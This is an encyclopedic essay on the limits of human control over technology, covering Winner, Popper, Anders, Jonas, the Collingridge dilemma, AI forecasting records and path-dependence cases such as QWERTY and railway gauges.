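# Limits of rational and voluntarist control over technological systems

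## What it means for reason or will to control a technology

Philosophers, engineers and social scientists study whether people can control the machines, methods and technical organisations they create, or whether these develop and spread in ways that nobody chose. Francis Bacon expected in the seventeenth century that science would extend human power over nature. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner collected later doubts about this expectation. These doubts concern the common-sense beliefs that people understand best the things they have made themselves, that they firmly control those things, and that a technology is a neutral means whose benefit or harm depends on its use.

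### Setting goals and reaching them

Engineers, managers and army officers mean different things by "control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) seeks a definition broad enough to cover a thermostat, a school teacher and a government. It defines an agent as in control when it can set goals that it could plausibly attain and can then reach them reliably. This excludes success by luck, such as winning a fair lottery, and outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

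Drawing on cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things) and on management theory, Chin and colleagues name four requirements.

- The agent must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, so that it learns what its own last action changed.
- It needs requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances it will meet. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it.
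- Where it works through subsystems or other people, their goals must agree with its own at the points where they meet.

A parcel company shows how these fit together. It decides which deliveries to promise, and drops a promise when snow closes the road. It tracks and reroutes its trucks, and keeps other means of transport for bad days. Its drivers want to arrive on time, or at least want the bonus for doing so, and their unrelated desires don't matter to the company.

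Nobody meets all four requirements perfectly, so control comes in degrees. It also depends on the agent and the goal. Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably reach it. An agent controls g if it has such a system available. The same agent may have no such system for another goal h, even if h is a sub-goal of g. For example, the company controls whether deliveries are on time, while the driver decides how to take each corner.

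Some social theorists reject this whole vocabulary. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, call control a fantasy. They hold that social systems run on their own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. They recommend watching how a system works and shaping its conditions instead, which Chin and colleagues answer is very close to what the parcel company does with its bonus. That seems right, but whether such indirect steering works reliably on a power grid or an AI industry is a factual question that no definition can settle.

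Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "plausibly" means, which creates a more awkward problem. A society that had stopped wanting anything its machines could not deliver would reach all its goals and so count as fully in control. Requiring that goals stay open to revision partly addresses this case, but only if someone can still tell whether people have revised a goal or abandoned it because their machines could not meet it.

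### Knowledge without will, and will without knowledge

Setting and reaching goals takes two different abilities, and either can be present without the other. Rational control means directing a technology by knowing its effects and planning accordingly. It relies on the sensing and deciding parts of the loop, since good decisions require a reasonably accurate model of the technology. Voluntarist control means directing a technology by deliberate choice, including the choice to stop. It relies on goal-setting and, where many people must act together, on agreement about goals.

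J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of someone who understood a technology but lacked the will to control it. In 1954 testimony quoted by Winner, Oppenheimer said that the 1949 hydrogen bomb programme was a tortured thing that made doubtful technical sense, so one could also argue against wanting it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet" that the argument was over. He understood what the device was, but his reluctance to develop it gave way once he saw how to build it.

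Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, predicted in 1947 that his science would help to concentrate power in unscrupulous hands. He wanted to prevent this, but thought that if he and his colleagues suppressed the work, it would pass to the most irresponsible engineers. Unlike Oppenheimer, he kept the will to control the technology but saw no way to do so. Both men were speaking about what scientists would or could do, so their words are weak evidence about what a determined government could have done.

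AI development is a recent example of will without knowledge. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, clearly wants to steer the technology, but he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. They choose a model's basic architecture, data and training method, but nobody designs the internal mechanisms that emerge. Developers therefore cannot explain precisely why a model picks one word over another, and they struggle to rule out behaviour they never intended. Anthropic's researchers had by then found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, which Amodei thought was a small fraction of the total.

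Amodei acknowledges, however, that his ignorance has limits. He compares training a model to growing a plant, and observes that people sometimes control systems, such as economies, that they understand only in principle. A gardener has to know what water and light do to a plant but doesn't need to know cell biology. Rational control requires knowledge of effects, and requires knowledge of mechanism only where nobody can predict the effects without it. Amodei worries that advanced AI is such a case.

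### A device, a system and a course of development

People who say that technology is or is not under control may mean different things by "technology". One is a single device, such as a truck. Another is a technological system, which consists of devices and the organisations, skills, rules and infrastructure that make them work. For trucks, these include roads, fuel stations, traffic law and driving schools. The largest is the long-run course of technology, meaning which inventions appear, in what order, and how far they spread.

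People can control every device in a technological system without controlling the system itself. Every driver on a motorway may control their own car perfectly while traffic jams form and suburbs sprawl, though none of them chose either. The general reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, is that the consequences of technical decisions usually emerge only at the level of a whole society, far from the people who made the decisions, and are almost impossible to trace back to any one decision.

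Controlling particular systems does not give control over the course of technology. Jacques Ellul, the French theorist who used the word "technique" for efficient methods of every kind, granted that any single technique may run into barriers, and Winner points out that Ellul never denied that governments choose which research to fund. But Ellul claimed that techniques as a whole advance regardless.

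Control over how a technology is used or developed also doesn't imply the ability to operate it. The parcel company controls its deliveries without controlling the steering wheel. A government might settle part of the course of technology by forbidding a whole line of research, even if it could never have safely run the machines that research would have produced. "Technology is out of control" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies what is out of control and which person or body has lost control of it.

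### The main positions

In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg sorted theories of technology in a chart by two questions: whether humans control its development and whether it is neutral between values.

| | Technology is autonomous | Humans control technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| Technology carries values | Substantivism | Critical theory |

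Instrumentalism, the common-sense position, holds that technology is a neutral means and that people decide its use, as in the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. It assumes control by both reason and will, because the user knows what the tool does and chooses what it is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of technology now reject the neutrality claim because anyone who designs an object makes it better suited to some goals than others. Martin Heidegger's deeper objection concerns how modern people see the world before they pick up any tool. But someone can reject neutrality and still think that people can control technology. Feenberg defends a position he calls critical theory, which holds that a technology frames a way of life and that citizens can still choose among such frames. For example, when citizens decide on a gun ownership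 law, they choose what sort of society to live in, which is a larger choice than what to do with a given gun.

Technological determinism covers two separate claims. The first is that technology shapes society. Winner states its strong form as two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. The second claim is that technology develops by a logic of its own. The thesis of autonomous technology takes this further and holds that no human will effectively guides the process. The thinkers Feenberg calls substantivists, including Heidegger, mostly accept this thesis and add that the values technology brings with it crowd out all others. Everyone in this debate agrees that people do the inventing, but autonomists hold that people do not decide what the next step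 will be.

One can hold either claim without the other. A society might freely choose to build railways and then find that they had reshaped its towns and working hours. Conversely, an invention may arrive and change very little. Hero of Alexandria, for example, built a primitive steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy.

Critics of the claim that technology is the primary cause of social change say that no one can separate its effects from those of climate, religion, markets and politics, and that a society's culture also shapes its tools. Winner accepts this difficulty but thinks it is a poor reason to drop the subject, given how much electrification and mass communications changed modern life. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes a similarly balanced view of AI, arguing that determinist thinking is good for identifying physical and energetic constraints that almost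 any future system will meet, but poor for recognizing how institutions and interests alter the course of development.

People who hold that society shapes technology now usually add that technology also shapes society, and that people can reclaim the power to choose, as in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026). *Beyond control* (Hipólito and Podosky, 2025) applies Feenberg's chart to AI and concludes that AI remains subject to control. It argues that talk of runaway machines hides the fact that those in control may not have the public's interest at heart. Control is relative to an agent, so a company can have it when the public does not.

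But the fact that people made a technology does not show that they direct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general shift among ethicists towards seeing technical development as the result of human choices, "although not necessarily the intended result". In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus takes up Winner's related complaint that a technology's social origins need not explain its consequences, and that once a design has settled, its effects may have little to do with the people who began it.

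### Unstoppable and freely chosen

Winner calls the view that people have never lost the ability to direct technical change "voluntarist". On this view, there are always people behind modernisation and industrialisation. James Watt and the Du Ponts followed their own ideas and interests, and states use investments, laws and subsidies to encourage the technologies they choose. Some societies, such as nineteenth-century China, opposed modern technology, and development began there only after a colonial power or an internal upheaval had removed the opposition.

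Winner noticed that writers who describe technical change as a series of free choices also describe it as a process that nothing can stop, often in the same book. The economist Clark Kerr, for example, described industrial societies full of decisions but also declared that the world had set its face towards industry and "there is no turning back". Winner calls this a paradox, and one that people rarely notice. The usual way to resolve it is to say that history fixes the limits and people choose within them. The critics have their own version of this answer. Ellul and Lewis Mumford never denied that human beings could take charge of technology, but said that they had not done so.

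The paradox appears in the AI industry. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the technology's progress is inexorable but that people can choose the order and manner in which it arrives: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he called the transition to powerful AI "inevitable" and also a test of who we are as a species. By September he was asking the industry to slow down, though The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that this did not mean halting technical progress.

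The long-run course of AI could be beyond anyone's control even if people can still adjust particular systems and the pace of development. Winner's objection to this kind of answer still has force. He argues that people have an odd kind of freedom if they can only ever choose the next step in the logic of technical expansion.

He reduces the matter to two questions. The first is whether there are important points in technical change at which no human will determines the result. The second is whether an obsessive attachment to technical change has worn away people's capacity to choose against it. Wiener's helplessness bears on the first question, and Oppenheimer's change of heart bears on the second.

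Evidence that the capacity to choose has eroded is harder to find than evidence of helplessness. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses treated AI as a given and left open only when and how to release it. Senator Richard Blumenthal accepted this assumption and concluded that a pause was unfeasible. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds the same fatalism among people who agree on little else, from those who fear that AI will destroy humanity to those who want to speed up its development. These findings fit Winner's suspicion, but they fit equally well with the possibility that Blumenthal judged the situation correctly. Transcripts cannot show whether a legislator has lost the capacity to choose or has weighed a pause and seen that it would fail. Distinguishing the two requires evidence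 of what happens when somebody does try to stop.

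## Why makers cannot fully foresee what their technologies will do

Rational control depends on knowing what a technology will do. Its makers usually know this best while a device is being tested, but philosophers have given several reasons why their knowledge later falls short. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries. Langdon Winner and Hans Jonas argued that the effects of separate acts combine and spread further than anyone can trace. Günther Anders thought that people could know exactly what a device would do and still be unable to picture it.

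### Predicting a discovery before anyone makes it

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories, Marxism among them, that claim to find laws of history and to forecast its next stages. He had worked out his main criticisms by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. His 1957 preface adds what he considered a refutation. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, lists its five steps:

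1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base predictions.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so its aim is mistaken.

Few people would dispute the first step, and the last three follow if the second is true. Popper's reason for the second step was that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. For example, anyone who had understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have made the discovery. Popper conceded that this was not a proof, and in 1982 he published one meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. The Stanford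 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* extends the conclusion to whole societies. The conclusion also applies to a computer that forecasts research, because its later results are part of the knowledge it would have to predict.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now. A professor could similarly tell a class that they cannot answer exam questions whose answers they do not know, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article grants that past discoveries mostly came as surprises and that future ones probably will too, but this conclusion comes from experience, and Popper had claimed to reach it by logic.

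The objection seems right, but it makes little difference to the control of technology, which is difficult even if surprises are only strongly expected. Another reply to Popper, which Mises Wire mentions but does not pursue, is that people can foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. But predicting a device is easier than predicting its effects. According to *Autonomous Technology*, children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began to treat its effect on them as a serious question.

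Popper thought that much could still be predicted. Most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", and he had no objection to economists making and testing them. Unconditional forecasts, such as the date of an eclipse, also succeed when a system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system comes close to meeting these conditions, but a modern society does not. Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change. A trend may be useful to know about, but nobody can safely project it forward without knowing those conditions.

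Karl Popper recommended piecemeal social engineering, in which planners pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for bad side effects and correct them. This needs much less foresight than a grand plan. However, it works only if the side effects appear while they are still easy to correct, and the Collingridge dilemma gives reason to doubt that they will.

### Many intended acts and a result nobody intended

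Winner was concerned with the effects of existing machines. He used "technological drift" to describe what happens when people develop many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and those technologies interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated.

One example is the arrival of the snowmobile among the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland, whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied. A schoolteacher brought the first one in the 1960s for fishing trips. Herders found that with snowmobiles they could round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The tame reindeer went wild, and the herds then shrank, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. The machines also cost money to buy and run, so many families had to sell animals. Some eventually left herding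 altogether, which brought unemployment to a society that had never had it. The Skolts had only chosen a faster way to herd, but their highly egalitarian society became hierarchical almost overnight.

Anyone could have foreseen that a snowmobile would need fuel and repairs, but hardly anyone would have guessed that it would affect the reindeer's fertility. Winner similarly notes that some effects of pesticides came as a surprise, while rising noise in cities could have been anticipated and limited before it became a hazard. He calls unintended consequences "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. People expect a new technology to do more than its makers had in mind. They welcome the good surprises and accept the bad ones as part of progress, which Winner calls a "voluntary determinism".

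If that is correct, drift is partly a failure of will, since nobody looked for many effects that a society could have discovered if it had wanted to. Reformers in Winner's day proposed studying the likely impacts of new technologies and warning the people affected. Winner doubted that this would be enough. In a democracy that works through interest groups, people organise once they know that something threatens them, but the victims of a new technology often learn of the threat only after the harm has occurred, when they can only ask for compensation. He also noticed that one official assessment repeatedly disclaimed any wish to restrain technology.

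Winner acknowledges that this uncertainty is not new. Solon of Athens warned that nobody can tell how something will end once it has begun, and Hannah Arendt held that every action starts unlimited chain reactions. Anyone who thinks modern technology poses a special problem has to explain what has changed.

Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that the reach of human action has changed. For most of history, a person's acts affected neighbours and contemporaries, and nature recovered from whatever people did to it. Morality required little predictive knowledge, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote consequences. Modern technology has effects that cover the planet, last for generations and often cannot be undone. These effects also accumulate. Each act changes the conditions for the next, so people keep facing situations for which past experience has not prepared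 them. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to know as much about the consequences of their acts as the scale of those acts demands. He thought they cannot fulfil this duty because predictive knowledge lags behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power.

Jonas says little about why foresight lags behind technical power, but Popper's remarks on eclipses suggest an explanation. Engineers get a device to work by isolating it and testing it repeatedly, which creates the conditions under which prediction succeeds. Those conditions disappear when millions of people start using the device for their own purposes. The lag can vary, however. Climate scientists can now predict some global effects of burning fuel far better than they could in 1972, although industry had already been burning it for two centuries by then.

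### Making what nobody can picture

Günther Anders described a failure that better prediction would not fix. He was born in Germany in 1902, studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled the Nazis in 1933 and settled in Vienna in 1950 after years of exile in the United States. His main work was published in German in 1956, but the first full English translation, Christopher John Müller's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared only in December 2025. Progressive Geographies announced the translation in *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025).

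The book's central idea is the Promethean gap, or gradient, named after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Anders held that each human faculty has its own limits, and that the capacity to make things has grown enormously while the others have hardly changed. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists four resulting gaps: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body.

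Anders's main case is the hydrogen bomb. Physicists can calculate how far its blast will reach and how many people it will kill, so in one sense they know what it does. But Anders thought nobody can imagine or mourn those deaths. People understand what it is to kill one person, but a hundred thousand deaths leave them cold, and they fall back on calculation.

Anders saw an example in Claude Eatherly, who at twenty-six flew a plane supporting the Hiroshima mission. Robert Bellafiore writes in Compact that Eatherly treated the flight as one more job. Later he suffered great anguish, attempted suicide several times and spent time in an institution. Anders corresponded with him for years and asked in one letter, "How should one repent 200,000?" The case only partly fits the theory, because Eatherly did come to feel something, though too late to affect what he did.

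*Fear of AI is nothing new* quotes a text published in English in 1962 in which Anders called modern people "inverted utopians" because they build a world they cannot imagine, while ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot build. He made no exception for experts or leaders. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he wrote that those who control the bomb are as incompetent as everybody else, through no fault of their own.

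Schraube (2005), in *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, finds two causes for the gap that Anders describes. One is the fixed limit of human feeling and imagination, and the other is the division of labour, which leaves hardly any worker able to picture the finished product. An employer or a government can act on the second by showing workers what they are helping to make, or by giving someone responsibility for the whole. Nobody can reorganise human feeling and imagination in that way, though Anders hoped that practice might extend them. He told his readers to widen their "moral fantasy", a practice that Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* compares to the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola.

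Reviewers of the translation admire Anders's diagnosis more than his remedy. Public Discourse (2026) finds his appeal to feeling too vague and notes that Anders himself said nobody could describe in advance how the imagination should be reshaped. The reviewer proposes Christian metaphysics, which would supply a standard for judging technologies but would not obviously help anyone picture a hundred thousand deaths. Dawsey, writing as a Marxist, objects that Anders blames a universal human failing and so overlooks competition, profit and the people who own the machines.

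Bellafiore notes that employees of the leading AI laboratories warn that their work could threaten humanity, but continue it. Anders would say that they can state the danger but cannot feel it. Dawsey's objection suggests, more simply, that they do feel it but work for companies that would fall behind competitors by stopping. Anders illustrated the gap with striking cases but never measured it, and the employees' behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right. Both could be true of the same person.

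### How AI forecasts from 2020 to 2024 turned out

Some dated forecasts about AI can now be checked. In August 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of how well AI models would score on several standard tests by June 2022, and he reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and the result was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about how well image classifiers would withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture, expecting 70.4% on a test where the best result was 66.6%.

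Longer-range forecasts of mathematical ability were also too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

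The MATH result illustrates Popper's second step, because the forecasters extended a trend and a later discovery changed the conditions behind it. Google's record-setting model, Minerva, did so well partly because researchers there prompted it to write out its reasoning before answering. They had published that method in January 2022, five months after the forecasters made their predictions.

Expert opinion changed just as abruptly. The research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. The date by which they collectively gave this a 50 percent chance moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, taken after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047.

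Forecasts about AI in the physical world and in society more often overestimated its progress or effects. In July 2020 Elon Musk said he was confident that Tesla would complete the basic functions of a fully self-driving car that year. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the cars still carried safety monitors. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. After that year's elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known political deepfakes. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Their sample could not include undetected fakes, so it is weaker evidence than Tesla's missed deadline.

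In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This was a conditional prediction about a repeatable process, the kind Popper allowed. But developers cannot tell from the loss which tasks a model will be able to do, and this is hard to work out by inspecting the model because it is opaque.

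These are a few prominent cases, not a random sample. In them, forecasters underestimated test scores in mathematics and academic knowledge, and overestimated robustness and how quickly AI would change roads and elections. A planner therefore couldn't have corrected for the errors by assuming that everything would happen sooner than predicted, or that everything would happen later.

### Jonas's rule for deciding in ignorance

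Makers have to decide what to do even when they can't know the ultimate consequences. Jonas thought this ignorance was itself a reason for restraint. His rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979) was that when forecasts of a technology's effects conflict and the stakes are high enough, the bad prognosis takes priority over the good one.

According to Franzini Tibaldeo's *The Heuristics of Fear* (2015), Jonas believed that people know what they do not want much sooner than they know what they want, and so they discover what they value by imagining its loss. He called this method the heuristics of fear. It takes some effort, because people readily fear what may soon happen to them but have to work at fearing for distant generations. The effort Jonas asked for is close to Anders's exercises of the imagination.

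Jonas argued that a bad forecast should outweigh a good one that is equally or more likely because we have a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist. Fear of loss alone does not justify this priority. Responsibility requires people who can bear it, so he placed their existence before any other object of responsibility. On this view, people may gamble with their own possessions but not with the whole human future, however good the odds or the prize.

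Inaction can also cause harms that no one can foresee. A government that blocks a new technology may be blocking a cure, and the interconnections that Winner described remain when people decide to do nothing. Cass Sunstein made this objection to the precautionary principle, a close relative of Jonas's rule, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that nearly every course of action, including regulation, might end badly, so a principle that forbids any action with that risk would rule out nearly all of them.

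Defenders of Jonas can reply that the rule covers only losses that are both total and irreversible. Most of the benefits that restraint gives up can still be gained later. Waiting may do terrible harm, and that harm is irreversible for people who die before a cure arrives, but humanity survives to correct the mistake. Jonas himself compared sacrificing the future to the present with sacrificing the present to the future, and wrote that in one case "the series goes on, and in the other it does not".

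This reply answers Sunstein's objection in most cases, but it makes the rule much narrower. The narrower rule gives no guidance on snowmobiles, television or city noise. It also fails where inaction might end in total loss, for example if the forbidden technology were the only defence against a pandemic that could kill everyone. Both using and forbidding the technology would then have a bad prognosis, and decision-makers would have to compare probabilities again.

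Users of the rule must also decide which catastrophes to take seriously, because the rule would forbid almost all research if every imaginable disaster counted. Judging which disasters are credible takes some foresight, and the rule was needed because foresight was lacking. But identifying one plausible route to disaster takes less foresight than predicting a technology's whole course. Physicists could identify a plausible route to nuclear war without being able to forecast the history of the Cold War.

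Checking how well the rule has worked is harder. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes Jonas as saying that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things then turn out well. That is fair to alarmists whose warnings people heeded, but when no disaster follows, a groundless warning can look just as successful.

Jonas also doubted that democracies would follow such a rule, because elected governments answer to people alive now, who bear the burden of restraint, while future generations have no vote or lobby.

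## Why technologies become hard to change before their effects are known

Popper's advice to proceed one step at a time assumes people will notice a mistake while it is still easy to correct. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people often notice a technology's harms too late. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the first half of this problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

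This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Its first half is a failure of rational control, for the reasons that Popper, Winner and Jonas gave. Its second half is a failure of voluntarist control, because by then people know what they want to change but find it too expensive to change.

### Dust, smog and lead

The car was one of Collingridge's own cases, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests his dilemma against later experience. When cars were new in Britain, people complained mainly about dust. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) named dust as the chief cause of feeling against cars. Hansard (1906) records a Cheshire MP asking what the government would do about the damage dust was causing farmers. The minister replied that local bodies kept sending him resolutions about it and he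 was passing them to the Royal Commission.

Tarred road surfaces largely solved the problem of cars raising dust. Smog and car-dependent suburbs came decades later, with mass car ownership. By then people had chosen their homes and jobs assuming they would drive.

Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well, because someone did foresee the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference in the 1920s that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. He predicted that conditions would worsen very gradually. The United States adopted leaded petrol anyway. Collingridge explained such cases by arguing that when a few experts dominate a field, their errors go unchallenged. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, call this the Kehoe problem,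 after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Early ignorance can therefore depend on who does the research as well as on how new the technology is.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* objects that a new technology need not bring unknown harms. Most pollution comes from flows of material and energy that scientists already understand, whatever machine produces them. Industrial countries reduced pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Tighter controls also cut the estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. The article concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but that history refutes the extreme claim that control is impossible.

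These successes came late, and the article admits that late control works only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse suddenly in the meantime. It also lists the kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including those with newly discovered causes, those that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

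### Sources of entrenchment

A technology is entrenched when so much depends on it that changing it is slow and costly. The simplest source of entrenchment is money already spent. The owner of an old machine will keep using it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert considers this the least interesting source because it disappears when the machine wears out.

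A technical system whose parts must fit together can outlast all of its original parts. The railway engineer George Stephenson took his track width of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the original equipment is still in use, but more than half of the world's railways have kept the width. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what remains. Each line also has to fit its neighbours. Many engineers today would prefer a broader track but do not think the gains would repay the cost of conversion. Spain, whose track width differs from that of France, put off converting because the work was estimated to cost $5 billion.

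Skills are also an investment, and their owners cannot sell them. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) describes how typewriter manufacturers in the 1890s adapted their machines to trained typists, because changing a keyboard cost less than retraining a typist.

A technology also creates groups whose interests depend on it. British collieries owned small, outdated coal wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate their owners. Puffert reports an estimate that modern wagons, owned by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the small wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

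Such interests can form before anyone knows whether the technology works as intended. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* describes this problem in the pursuit of European-style sustainability goals for biofuels. The sugar industry gained firm control over production and over how people discussed the benefits while the evidence on biofuels' environmental effects was still inconclusive. Policymakers then faced both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once, because they did not yet know the effects of a technology that was already hard to change.

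Winner's *Autonomous Technology* describes another reason technologies become hard to change, which he calls the technological imperative. A technology works only if its surroundings supply what it needs, so people who adopt it have to rebuild those surroundings. A car needs roads, fuel and mechanics, and these in turn need quarries, refineries and training. A country may freely choose to have cars, but they won't be useful without most of the rest. If it later decides against them, it has to rebuild its surroundings again while people are living in them.

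### How early choices can fix the outcome

Entrenchment matters more because the best technology may not be the one that becomes entrenched. The economist Arthur (1989) showed why in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. His model applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them, for example because manufacturers learn from experience.

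Suppose that technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Half of the users prefer A by 10 units of benefit, and the other half prefer B by 10. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 units to its value. For a user who prefers A:

- value of A = 50 + 0.5 × (number who have adopted A)
- value of B = 40 + 0.5 × (number who have adopted B)

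Only the gap of 10 between the starting values matters, not the values themselves. B makes up that gap when its lead reaches 10 / 0.5 = 20 adopters. If 30 people have adopted A and 50 have adopted B, each technology is worth 65 to this user. After one more person adopts B, B is worth 65.5, and the user chooses it despite preferring A. Users who prefer B also choose it, so from then on everyone does, and its lead can only grow. If A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, everyone chooses A instead, and A's lead can only grow.

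Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. One technology is certain to reach the required lead eventually. With these numbers it takes 441 adopters on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

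In the model, correction also becomes more expensive while a government waits for evidence, because each new adopter of B raises the subsidy needed to win back people who naturally prefer A. That subsidy must exceed half a unit per user when B leads by 21, 40 units when it leads by 100, and 490 units when it leads by 1,000.

In this version neither technology is better for everyone, but Arthur also gave another, which Puffert sets out, in which all users have the same preferences and the worse technology wins. A is worth 10 units to its first adopter and gains 1 unit with every ten adoptions. B starts at 4 but gains 3 units with every ten. The first user sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after that, so no one adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

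The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that someone would notice this opportunity. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to early users and recover the money later. But this works only if somebody owns B and can foresee how much it will improve, and people usually lack that foresight when a technology is new. Arthur's model is also limited by its assumptions that users cannot wait and that they ignore what later users will choose. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the work, he acknowledged that two technologies can share a market if their gains from adoption level off. He also expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market, because they become more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric companies, for example, run out of good sites for dams.

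### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

David's typewriter history became the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1860s and 1870s partly to stop the typebars from jamming. Other typewriter designs soon removed that problem, some with more sensible keyboards. But touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, was first taught on QWERTY machines. Offices bought those machines because typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

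August Dvorak patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s which found that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had standardised the industry too early "on the wrong system".

In "Typing Errors" (*Reason*, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis report that several major libraries could not find the Navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard, and that a copy turned up with an organisation called Dvorak International. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 typists given extra training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging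 the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. One expert also reported that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent and was then a Navy officer, had run the experiment himself.

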